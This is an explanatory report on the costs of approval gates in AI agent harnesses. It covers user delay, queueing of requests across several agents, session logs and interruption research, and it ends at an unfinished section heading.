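# What Users Lose While AI Agents Wait for Approval

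## How an approval gate works and who pays for the pause

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, choosing the steps as it goes and acting on files, websites or other software. Definitions vary, but most include some independent planning, decision-making and action toward a goal that the user sets, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA to organisations that deploy agents. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, sends it requests, reads the replies, carries out the actions they call for and feeds back the results, repeating this until the work ends, as Joshi explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026).

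Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can hold an action back. An approval gate is a point where an agent must stop until a person allows or refuses its next action. The message asking that person to decide is the approval prompt, which is different from the prompts that users type to a model. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval gates in 15.

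Coding agents mostly stop for approval of shell commands, which are typed instructions that start programs and change files, and of network use. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code needs a person's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network access, according to the company's *Permission modes*. OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine where it edits files and runs commands without asking. It asks before editing a file outside its working folder or running a command that needs the network, and it always asks before calling an outside tool labeled "destructive", according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

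Agents that browse the web for consumers ask for approval at different points. Google's agent in the Chrome browser is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. It may have the user take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or open an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google's blog post on the feature, *The new era of browsing*, gives two examples of such gates, a purchase and a social-media post.

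Most of these lists have the agent ask for approval when the damage could be large or hard to undo. OpenAI sorted actions this way for its browsing agent Operator. The *Operator System Card* names payments, emails and the deletion of calendar events as actions that call for safeguards such as explicit confirmation. Sources that share this principle still classify the same action differently. IMDA counts sending a communication as irreversible, along with payments and permanent deletions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists sending an email as a recoverable action, which the agent takes without asking and then reports to the user. IMDA's classification is probably the better one, because an email sent to the wrong customer is hard to take back.

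How often a gate stops the agent depends on which actions the builder requires a user to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex agents, 720, or about one in fourteen, crossed the sandbox boundary, and each of those would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Wang and colleagues report that a single request to rework a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code.

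### One pause, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent at 2:00 p.m. to replace an outdated library in her company's billing software, then goes into a meeting. Her settings require her approval for any command that needs the network. At 2:04 the agent reaches a command that would download the new library, and the harness puts a prompt on her screen. When the meeting ends at 3:56, she sees a notification on her phone. She returns to her desk, opens the session, reads the command and allows it at 4:04, and the agent continues.

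| Stretch of the pause | Length | Reviewer time? | User delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, but nobody has noticed | 1 h 52 min | No | Yes |
| Noticed, but not yet opened | 7 min 50 s | No | Yes |
| Opened, read and decided | 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| Agent resumes | A moment | No | Yes |

Reviewer time is the time a person spends reading a request and deciding on it, which is ten seconds in this example. User delay is the extra time the task takes to finish because the agent stopped, including any time when nobody is looking at the request. Here it is two hours. If she had been at her desk, the same decision might have delayed the task by fifteen seconds.

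The longest stretch of the pause depends on whether she hears about the request at all. In *Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described steering a desktop session from a phone and having it stall on a permission request that nobody was there to see. Several companies now send such alerts. Anthropic offers a push notification when Claude needs a decision during a remotely controlled session, and GitHub (2026) shows on the phone whether a remote session of its Copilot agent is in progress, finished or waiting for input. An alert does little for someone whose phone is face down on a meeting table. She also can't easily plan around the request, because she doesn't know when or whether it will come. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at one large technology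 company, and one said that a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Users who notice a request can't always answer it immediately, partly by design. Some harnesses let users approve requests with one tap from anywhere. Joshi describes a more careful design, where one tap is enough only for commands without a risk warning, and users can only refuse from a notification on a locked phone. Joshi lists slower approval as a drawback. If the download in the example carried a warning, the developer would have had to open the full request to approve it, even with her phone in her hand.

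Meanwhile the software has to keep the request intact. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes for company systems, the harness saves a snapshot of the proposed action with all its details, sends the request to the approver and suspends that line of work. If the approver says yes, the harness restores the snapshot and the agent continues from where it stopped. If the approver says no, the harness returns the reason, which the agent can pass on to the user. The snapshot keeps the action from changing during the wait, but a price or a shared file may still change.

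Joshi describes three policies for when nobody answers: wait indefinitely, wait indefinitely but send one reminder, or refuse on the person's behalf after a set time. Joshi also tested other harnesses by hand and could identify the policy in five of them. Four of those wait indefinitely, though this count rests on the author's notes and comes without versions or dates. Waiting indefinitely keeps the software from answering for the person, but a request from a job scheduled at night can wait forever. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the human supervisor is out of reach. Claude Code does something similar in runs that a script starts, where an action that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it. A time limit would not have given the developer her two hours back, however, because she would have come out of the meeting to a refused download and a half-finished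 task.

Anyone measuring a pause has to decide when the clock starts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency among the evidence that human approval is effective. For agents with more freedom, it splits a handover to a person into parts, including the time to acknowledgment and the time until the person is competently in control. IMDA suggests tracking how long people take to review, since very short times may come from tired or overly trusting reviewers. If the clock started when the request went out, it would record two hours for the developer, which would look like careful deliberation even though the developer glanced at the request for only ten seconds.

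A user may lose less time than the two hours the gate adds. Suppose the remaining work takes twenty minutes. Without the gate, the agent would have finished at 2:24, when the developer was in her meeting and had no use for the result. With the gate, it finishes at 4:24, about twenty minutes after she got back to her desk, so she loses only about twenty minutes. A customer whose invoices fail until the new library is in place loses the full two hours.

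### What the gate blocks, what it covers and who answers

Some gates stop everything the agent is doing, while others stop only the action that needs approval. Under the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the agent receives a notice that approval is pending and can take up other tasks, tell the user about the request or plan an alternative while it waits. The developer's agent could spend the meeting on documentation, or on tests that don't need the new library. The time saved depends on the task. If everything that remains needs the library, the agent runs out of other work within minutes and then sits idle, as it would under a gate that stops everything.

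A builder can also drop the gate, so that individual actions don't have to wait, and have a person check afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this pattern, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before committing to it or letting the agent continue. But some mistakes can't be repaired afterwards, so builders tend to keep the gate for payments and deletions.

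Approval gates also differ in how much one approval covers. Wang and colleagues found that prompts in the products they surveyed mostly cover a single command or call. Devin, a coding agent, instead requests approval once for its plan and again for the finished code. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves the proposal. An approval can also cover a batch of actions that is smaller than a whole plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises, for example, using one prompt for five file changes.

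Approving a plan appeals to someone with a meeting to attend because she can do it before she leaves. The developer could have read the plan at 2:02, while she was still at her desk, and the download would have been in it. Whether that spares her the later prompt depends on the product. When she approves a plan in Claude Code, she also chooses whether to keep approving each edit. Google's browsing agent asks her to approve a plan at the start and may still stop at sensitive steps. She also gives up some detail, because a line in a plan that reads "install the new library" does not show the exact command or the address the file will come from.

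So far the person who waits has also been the person who decides, but in companies they are often different people. The *Agent-First Tool API* design sends each request to the approver the company has designated for that tool. IMDA's case studies include X0PA, a recruitment software firm whose customers' recruiters and hiring managers still make the decisions on shortlists and final selection. They also include the data-privacy company Terminal 3, where the human resources director authorises a payroll agent before each monthly run and caps the total transfer. If the developer's employer wants a security colleague to approve every download, the colleague spends the ten seconds and the developer loses the two hours. The colleague controls how long the request waits and loses nothing by leaving it until five o'clock.

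The reviewer can be a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in a person's place. Codex offers an automated reviewer as a setting but still sends approval requests to the user by default. Recent versions of Claude Code use an automated reviewer by default for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, so a developer who gets a prompt for every command has usually chosen that, or their employer has. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

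### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule is that a person should review an action when the harm the review is expected to prevent exceeds the loss the review causes. That expected harm grows with the chance that the action is bad, the damage it would do, and the chance that the reviewer would stop it. The rule yields a review threshold, the level of risk above which an action goes to a person for approval. If each review causes a greater loss, the threshold should rise and fewer actions should reach a person.

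Builders have fairly developed ways to think about the harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), for instance, describes a gate that classes every action by whether it can be undone and how much damage it could do, then blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and leaves the rest to a human. Both criteria describe harm, but the cost of a review also matters and can decide whether to ask for one. Suppose an hour of the developer's time is worth $60. If the review costs only her reading time, it costs 17 cents, and asking about almost any download is worth it. If every hour of delay to the billing software also costs her company $50, the same review costs about $100, and asking about a routine download from a well-known source no longer seems worth it. Trębacz and colleagues call the productivity costs of such stops large but put no figure on them. The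 question from here on is what to count in the cost of a review.

A gate's friction cost is everything the user loses to it apart from reviewer time. User delay is the most visible part. Another part is the resumption cost, which is the time and errors it takes to get back into a task after an interruption. Users also get annoyed, and some abandon the task or the tool. Repeated prompts can weaken the gate's protection when people approve them by reflex or change their settings to stop them.

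## How much longer a task takes when the agent must wait

If a task meets n gates and the average answer takes time R, the gates add n × R to the task. R is measured from the moment the agent sends the prompt, and the formula assumes the agent does nothing else while it waits.

The average covers two very different situations. Suppose a share p of the prompts reach a user who is at the screen and answers in time r. The rest reach an empty chair and take a much longer time s. Then

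expected delay = n × [p × r + (1 − p) × s]

Suppose an agent stops for approval 12 times during a task. The user answers in 15 seconds when present, which is 70% of the time, and in 10 minutes otherwise. The average wait is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 600 = 190.5 seconds, so the 12 stops add 2,286 seconds, or about 38 minutes. About 36 of those minutes, or 94% of the total, come from requests made while the user is away.

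| Change to the example | Added delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 38 min |
| User decides twice as fast when present | 37 min |
| User is away for 15% of prompts, not 30% | 21 min |
| User returns after 5 minutes, not 10 | 20 min |
| Half as many gates | 19 min |

Most of the delay comes from the user being away, and reading time adds little. One ten-minute absence delays the task as much as forty prompts answered at the desk, while making prompts quicker to read saves only about a minute. Most answers in the example take 15 seconds, but multiplying that by the twelve prompts gives an estimate of three minutes, which is too low because it leaves out absences.

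Even the average length of an absence is a misleading guide to how long requests wait. In another invented example, a user takes ten 3-minute breaks and a one-hour lunch. These absences average about 8 minutes, but lunch accounts for 60 of the 90 minutes away. If requests arrive at random moments, two-thirds of those made while the user is away come during lunch, and they wait half an hour on average. The average wait for all requests made while the user is away is 20.5 minutes.

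The delay is shorter when the agent has other work to do while it waits. If the agent in the twelve-gate example had two minutes of useful work left at each gate, the prompts the user answered at the desk would add no time, and each absence would add eight minutes. The total would fall from 38 minutes to 29.

### Why cases split into fast and slow

Some systems send a whole case to a reviewer once, or not at all. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, give a simple model of this for agents that check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. Every case takes the automated time A, most of which goes on calls to outside services. A share q of cases also goes to a person and takes the review wait W on top. So

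expected time = A + q × W

However, no single case takes the expected time. A case that skips review takes A, and a reviewed case takes A + W. If the times within each path vary little compared with W, completion times form a fast group and a slow group, and the average can fall in the gap between them.

The model's parameters are symbols with no values fitted to data, but the authors report a matching pattern from their own deployment. Roughly four in five cases finished the same day, and the remaining fifth, which went to human review, finished within a week. Before the agents arrived, the median case took two to three days. If every reviewed case took the full week, review would add 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 days to the average, but that average would describe neither group. An applicant whose case went to review could wait longer than a typical applicant did under the old process, even though the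 average had improved.

Because this model holds W fixed, sending fewer cases to review makes the slow group smaller but doesn't speed up anyone still in it. But reviewers with a shorter queue would probably get to each case sooner, so lowering q may also lower W.

Coding tasks with many gates don't divide as neatly into fast and slow groups. In the twelve-gate example, the user is away for an average of 3.6 prompts per task. If the user is equally likely to be away at each prompt, independently of the others, only about one task in seventy has no absences, so the fast group almost disappears. With a single such gate, 70% of tasks would be nearly undisturbed.

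### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public figures on how long agents run before stopping. A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Users can easily wait 45 seconds, but they walk away during long turns, so an approval request late in a long turn is probably the most likely to come when nobody is there.

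Requests for approval account for a fairly small share of the times Claude Code stops itself. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, which Claude classified, 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic describes these stops as a complement to the permission system, so the 11% probably leaves out most prompts that the harness raises on its own. A question about approaches still delays the user's task, just as an approval prompt does. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

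*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for users who stay at the screen. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with CowPilot, an open-source browsing agent that lets the user step in at any point. On the ten standard tasks, the agent's steps took 93.1 seconds per task and the person's took 23.9. On tasks that participants chose themselves, the figures were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. The person therefore accounted for about a fifth of the time or less, at about 15 seconds per human step. Those steps were actions such as clicks and corrections, not approvals. Because the participants were there to work with the agent, the study also doesn't cover the long absences that add the most to task time.

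No company or research group appears to have published a distribution of how long users take to answer approval prompts. The nearest public source is *TraceLab* (2026), for which Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected logs from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The average session had 101 tool calls, and one session in ten had 176 or more. Trębacz and colleagues report that about one in fourteen actions by agents inside OpenAI crosses a boundary. At that rate, the invented task's twelve gates would take roughly 170 actions, which makes it a long session but not an extreme one.

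The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 52 users and 8,058 sessions. It gives the gap before each message that a user typed:

| Gap before the user's next message | Length |
|---|---|
| Median | 86 seconds |
| Exceeded by one gap in ten | About 15 minutes |
| Exceeded by one gap in a hundred | About 11 hours |
| Average | About 40 minutes |

The average is nearly 28 times the median, compared with about 13 times in the invented example. A few long absences account for nearly all the idle time, with about 90% of it coming from gaps longer than an hour. The gaps include time spent reading, thinking, typing and sleeping, and most come after the agent has finished a request, so they can't stand in for approval times. But they do show how developers come and go around an agent.

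Approvals are hard to find in these logs because the released data omit explicit approval events. For Codex, the researchers could compare the full time around each tool call with the time the tool ran. The median difference was 0.16 seconds, and only one call in a hundred exceeded 10.2 seconds. These figures cover all calls, including those that needed no approval, and they include software overhead. They therefore give an upper limit on total waiting around these calls, but can't be used to estimate how long a user takes to answer a prompt.

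Plan approvals are more informative because the call Claude Code makes when a plan is ready stays open until the user responds. SyFI TraceLab counts 672 of these calls, which lasted about 239 hours in total, or about 21 minutes each. That is more than six times the average response time in the invented example. A plan takes longer to read than a single command, but a 21-minute average is hard to explain by reading time alone, and a few overnight waits could account for much of the total.

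*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of 35,037 production coding sessions. The median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight. The pauses include waits for approval, for the user's next instruction and for results from other agents, and the paper doesn't report these separately.

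Login approvals are a comparison from outside AI. *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of Duo, a service that sends a request to a user's phone after the user enters a password, measured the time from the password to the completed approval. It found a pronounced long tail, even though these users had just tried to log in and the requests expired after one minute. The study counted only successful sign-ins, and any log of this kind understates waiting because it omits requests that nobody answered in time.

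### Several agents, one person

A user who runs several agents can keep one waiting while busy with another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for clarifying questions, which an agent asks when it lacks information the task needs. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the answer, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the user. The user is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

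The model adds up four costs:

- the delay weight of each unfinished task, which is what one period of delay costs on that task
- the cost of each search, in computing and tool use
- a fee for each question submitted, for interrupting the person
- a fee for each answer, for the person's time

This example of the delay part again uses invented numbers. The developer has one agent fixing the billing software and another updating documentation. Both are waiting for her approval and have nothing else to do. In half of all ten-minute periods, she is free to answer one request, so the first request she takes waits two periods on average and the second waits four. Each period of delay costs $4 for the billing fix and $1 for the documentation.

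If she takes the billing request first, the expected delay cost is 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = $12. If she takes the documentation request first, it is 1 × 2 + 4 × 4 = $18. If each agent had its own reviewer, the cost would be $10. Sharing one reviewer therefore adds $2 if she starts with billing and $8 if she starts with documentation. A harness that shows requests in order of arrival will lead to the $18 cost whenever the documentation agent stops first.

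Ranking requests by delay weight works here because only the developer can answer them. It can fail when agents might find answers on their own. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score computed separately for each task always identifies the right question to answer first. In their three-task example, Task A is urgent, with a delay weight of 4, and a search has a 75% chance of answering its question. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a weight of 0.5 and no chance, so only the person can answer its question.

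| Tasks waiting | Cost if A goes first | Cost if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one, first. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which frees the person to answer C in the next period. Answering A first would most likely leave both B and C in the queue. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone can't give the right order in both.

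This result applies only partly to approval gates, because an agent can't look up permission in old records. When every request needs the person and no agent has other work, the same paper shows that the best policy is to take requests in order of delay weight. The harder problem returns if an agent might manage without approval, for instance by finding a copy of the library already on the machine.

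The finding on when to ask applies better to approvals. In the paper's model, an agent with plenty of other work should often ask right away, even though it isn't stuck yet. A person can answer while the agent does that work, whereas a search takes time the agent could spend on it. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the records have a 50% chance of holding the answer and the person is free half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An identical agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, and the chance that the person ends up answering rises from 50% to 75%. For approvals, this favours raising a request as soon as the agent knows it will need one. If the download comes up in half an hour, a ten-minute wait that starts now doesn't delay the task.

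Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy for coordinating many agents. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then penalizes each question for the delay it imposes on the others. On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was also lower than that of three standard rules: 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

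They also ran the policies with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a scripted person supplying the answers. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the new policy did no better than always asking. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, it saved 11%, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The person's availability mattered much more than the policy. With expensive searches, the new policy's average cost tripled, from 13.4 to 40.3, when the person was available a quarter of the time instead of always.

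Several assumptions limit what these savings mean for approval gates. Every answer in the model is correct and no action does any harm, so a policy that got approvals from a careless reviewer would look as good as one that got them from a careful reviewer. Part of the savings also comes from agents finding information themselves, which has no direct counterpart when they need permission. The model also has the person answer at most one question per period. The authors note that people often check in and answer several at once. If the developer cleared both requests in one minute at the desk, the order would hardly matter, and her absence would again account for nearly all the delay.

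Some harnesses already support answering in batches. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent system in which several agents can have approval requests open at once. Each request has its own identifier and appears as a message with buttons in the user's Telegram chat, so the user can respond in any order and each answer reaches the right agent. However, the identifiers don't show which request is holding up the most valuable work.

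### What a paused session holds, and when a request expires

A waiting agent does little computing, but it still occupies resources. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* explains that the sandbox, terminal state and conversation history must stay available for the session to resume. Some hosting services do this by reserving a machine. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, studied Amazon's AgentCore, which gives each conversation its own virtual machine. AgentCore doesn't charge for processor time while the agent waits, but it keeps the machine reserved until the customer closes the conversation or, by default, 15 minutes pass without activity. In a customer-service test, conversations averaged 33 seconds. A customer who let them time out held each machine for 933 seconds and needed 28 times as many machines for the same traffic.

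A session waiting for approval holds a machine, just as those conversations did while waiting for a model. Closing the session promptly is harder, because the work isn't finished. If the harness has saved the session's state, as in the snapshot design of *Agent-First Tool API*, it can release the machine and rebuild the session when the answer comes. That design also returns an estimated wait time to the agent, which could help a harness decide whether releasing the machine is worthwhile.

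Long waits also make the next step more expensive. Model providers temporarily store the text a model has already processed in a prefix cache, and reading from it costs about a tenth as much as processing the text again. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed, sessions began to lose this cache after about five minutes of inactivity, and nearly all had lost it after an hour. They estimate that keeping every cache through the users' pauses would have cut the total bill by at most 12.8%, or about 19 cents for each affected step. For a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour, 19 cents is about eleven seconds of work, so the added computing cost is small compared with a delay of even ten minutes.

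A time limit on requests shortens the wait and keeps these losses from growing. In the twelve-gate example, refusing any request that goes unanswered for five minutes would cut the delay from 38 minutes to 20. But it would also block an average of 3.6 actions per task, and only about one task in seventy would have no refusals. Repeated or unfinished work would offset much of the time saved.

If approvals followed the same pattern as the typed replies in the SyFI TraceLab data, a 15-minute limit on waiting would refuse about one in ten of the requests that the user would eventually have answered. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require a limit of about 11 hours.

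The session may have its own time limit, and if that runs out before the user responds, the request can disappear too. *SemaClaw* deals with this by restarting the session's clock whenever the user interacts with the session, including by opening the approval prompt. This protects a user who is slow but active, though not one who is away in a two-hour meeting.

It would help if the harness could detect from the start whether anyone was there. In Joshi's own harness, a turn can count as watched only if it is marked as coming from a message that a person typed. The harness therefore treats a job that a schedule starts at night as unwatched from the beginning, without waiting to detect that no one is there. But the mark doesn't show whether the developer left for a meeting after typing her request.

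Requests with no time limit avoid false refusals, but they can be out of date by the time the user answers. In the SyFI TraceLab data, the longest gap before a user returned to a session was about 31 days. An approval that late would permit a command the agent chose for a month-old version of the project. A harness that keeps requests open that long should check that nothing relevant has changed before it runs the command. If something has, it needs to ask the user again, and the task has to wait for another approval.

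## What a pause does to the user's attention

A user who watches an agent run can answer each approval prompt quickly but gets little else done. If the user does other work in the meantime, they may miss the prompt, and they have to interrupt that work to answer it.

Suppose the developer's agent has a twenty-minute run with one gate somewhere in it. At $60 an hour, watching the whole run costs $20 of her time. If she turns to other work and the prompt goes unanswered for ten minutes, the delay to the billing software costs about $8, at $50 an hour. Leaving looks cheaper by almost $12, provided her other work is worth as much as usual. But she also loses time breaking off that work to answer the prompt and picking it up again. At a dollar a minute, switching would have to take nearly twelve minutes of her time before watching became the better choice. Most of the evidence on whether it takes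 that long predates AI agents.

### Watching and leaving

Pu and colleagues studied this choice by interviewing 12 people who use agents daily (four software engineers, four designers and four researchers) about their last two or three waits. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow, and watching often felt like wasted time. One interviewee also missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it.

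Eleven of the 12 users said they switched to another work task during waits, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they intended. Users couldn't tell how long a wait would last, so the researchers tried having a language model predict it from the early part of a run. The predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the wait.

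The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat. A user can ask it about the run, draft the next instruction or review choices the agent made without being told to. The panel can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people tried it, eight making short videos and eight building small web tools. Each spent about 15 minutes on a task with the panel and about 15 on one without it, and the researchers encouraged them to do whatever they would normally do while waiting.

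| | Without side chat | With side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waits logged | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 | 7 |
| Attention drifted from the task (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress during the wait (1–7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.0 |

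The ratings are medians, and the difference in the last row could easily be chance.

With the panel, participants said they noticed the agent finishing because they had stayed on the same page. They would probably have noticed an approval prompt for the same reason. But staying took effort, as the rise in mental demand shows. Participants had to interpret the panel's suggestions and relate them to the agent's work, and suggestions that were too far ahead were especially tiring. The panel filled the wait with more work on the same task, so it didn't give users a rest or free them for anything else.

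It's less clear that staying helped them judge what the agent was doing. Six participants caught unwanted choices while the agent was still working, but the group's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed. A user can be present for every approval prompt and still not know enough to answer it well.

The 35% figure probably understates how often attention wandered. It covers other browser tabs but not other programs, and one participant kept the agent's tab open while using a phone. The study also has larger limits. All the participants worked at one technology company and did assigned tasks in a single session of about an hour, and five said the panel interested them partly because it was new. The design also can't separate the effect of the chat from that of the suggestions.

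The main limit in applying this evidence to approval gates is that the users were waiting for the agent to finish. When a run stops at a gate while the user is reading email, they return to an approval prompt instead of a completed run, and then have to wait again while the agent does the remaining work.

### How a short absence holds up the next gate

Office workers' responses to alerts give some idea of how long that prompt might wait. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) used two weeks of computer logs from 27 people at Microsoft to track what they did after email and instant-message alerts. They switched to the program behind the alert within 15 seconds for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts. When they didn't switch that quickly, they took an average of about seven and a half minutes for email and nearly nine for instant messages.

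The instant-message figures are close to those in the invented twelve-gate example, in which the user answers 70% of prompts in 15 seconds and the rest in ten minutes. The resemblance is only weak evidence, because many of the alerts needed no reply and some of the later switches were probably people checking their inbox on their own schedule. Some participants also said they answered messages quickly because someone was waiting. Users probably feel less obliged to answer an agent quickly, unless they think about the customer waiting behind the request.

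After switching, people stayed away longer than the alert required. On average, they took about nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left after an email alert, and eight minutes after an instant message. In that time, they opened emails at about seven times their usual rate. Suppose the developer leaves her agent to answer an instant message, expecting to be gone for a minute, and the agent reaches a gate just as that minute ends. If she is away for the average eight minutes, the prompt goes unanswered for seven.

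Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took significantly longer to return to a window when less than a quarter of it was visible than when more than three-quarters was. Several participants said that seeing the old window reminded them to go back. A user whose terminal is hidden behind an email program gets no such reminder, so she finds the prompt only when she decides to check.

An alert can bring the user back sooner, but it interrupts whatever she left to do. Six participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment described this second interruption, in which they had to drop a side task because the agent had stalled or needed input. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere," and they kept checking even when no alert came.

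Users who run several agents make more of these switches. Four participants said they did this in their ordinary work, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track. A developer who leaves the billing agent to check on the documentation agent may get a prompt from a third, and each time she returns to one, she has to remember a different task. The experiment gave people one task at a time, so it didn't measure how fast the burden of switching grows with the number of agents.

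### What it takes to get back into a task

Researchers measure resumption cost mainly as extra time before the next step and as extra errors. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) showed that even an interruption of a few seconds can cause extra errors. In the study, 300 students repeated a seven-step task in which the letters of the word UNRAVEL gave the order of the steps. Each step was a simple choice about the characters on the screen, such as whether one was underlined or in italics. After about every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it. The task then continued with no reminder of which step came next.

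After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, the students did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% at other points. After interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The interruptions did not increase mistakes within the steps themselves, and the effect was gone by the second step after the interruption. The longer interruptions slowed the next step by only about 0.3 seconds and the shorter ones did not measurably slow it, so most students who lost their place probably didn't notice.

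A ten-second approval is longer than either kind of interruption. If the developer is moving customer records by hand, in a fixed order, a prompt from her agent could make her skip or repeat a step. The risk is probably smaller when her place is visible on the screen. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier experiments, many with richer displays, usually found slower restarts and no extra errors, perhaps because people took time to find their place. Hodgetts and Jones at Cardiff University found such a slowdown on a seven-step computer task, where an interruption of only five seconds made people slower than normal on the next step, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009).

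Over a longer stretch of work, people can make up the lost time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager answering emails. Each person answered one set of 12 emails without interruption and two other sets while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the questions, they took 22.8 minutes for the uninterrupted set and between 20 and 21 minutes for each interrupted set. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite, but wrote slightly less.

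They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort, with the average stress rating rising from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. An employer who measured only output might therefore conclude that approval prompts do no harm. Their speed did not depend on whether the supervisor's question concerned personnel matters or something unrelated, such as hot dogs for the company party. If that holds for programming, a prompt about the developer's current project may disrupt her as much as any other.

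This result is compatible with the extra errors in the UNRAVEL task. Each email took about two minutes and stayed on the screen, so participants had little to remember, and the researchers counted typing and spelling mistakes rather than skipped steps. Programmers may have much more to remember. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session whenever someone had been inactive for at least 15 minutes. Programmers made their first edit within a minute of starting in only 10% of sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

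Programmers may have spent much of that time finding their place. In 1,213 sessions with more detailed logs, they edited without first moving to another part of the code only 7.5% of the time. They started editing within a minute 35% of the time when they went straight back to the block of code they had last edited, and 16% of the time when they looked elsewhere first.

Half an hour would easily exceed the twelve minutes at which watching starts to take less of the developer's time. But only part of the time before the first edit is spent resuming work. Parnin and Rugaber didn't know why each break happened, and they suspect that people in the slowest sessions were debugging, which can take a long time before any edit. Others may have started something new. The breaks also resemble a lunch or a meeting more than a ten-second approval, so the figures are weak evidence about prompts that a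 user answers quickly.

Iqbal and Horvitz found that after the diversion itself, people took on average another 11 to 17 minutes to settle back into the task they had left. In the meantime, they switched between windows more than twice as often as before the alert. After 27% of alerts, they took more than two hours to resume. Participants blamed some of the long delays on losing context, but they also had other work to do, some of which may have been more important. We can't tell from the logs whether a given delay came from lost context or a change in priorities.

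How much the developer loses depends mostly on what she does after she answers the prompt. If she allows the command and goes straight back to her other work, she probably loses seconds and runs some risk of a slip. If the prompt leads her to check email and then a chat message, she could easily lose more than twelve minutes.

### Where the 23 minutes came from

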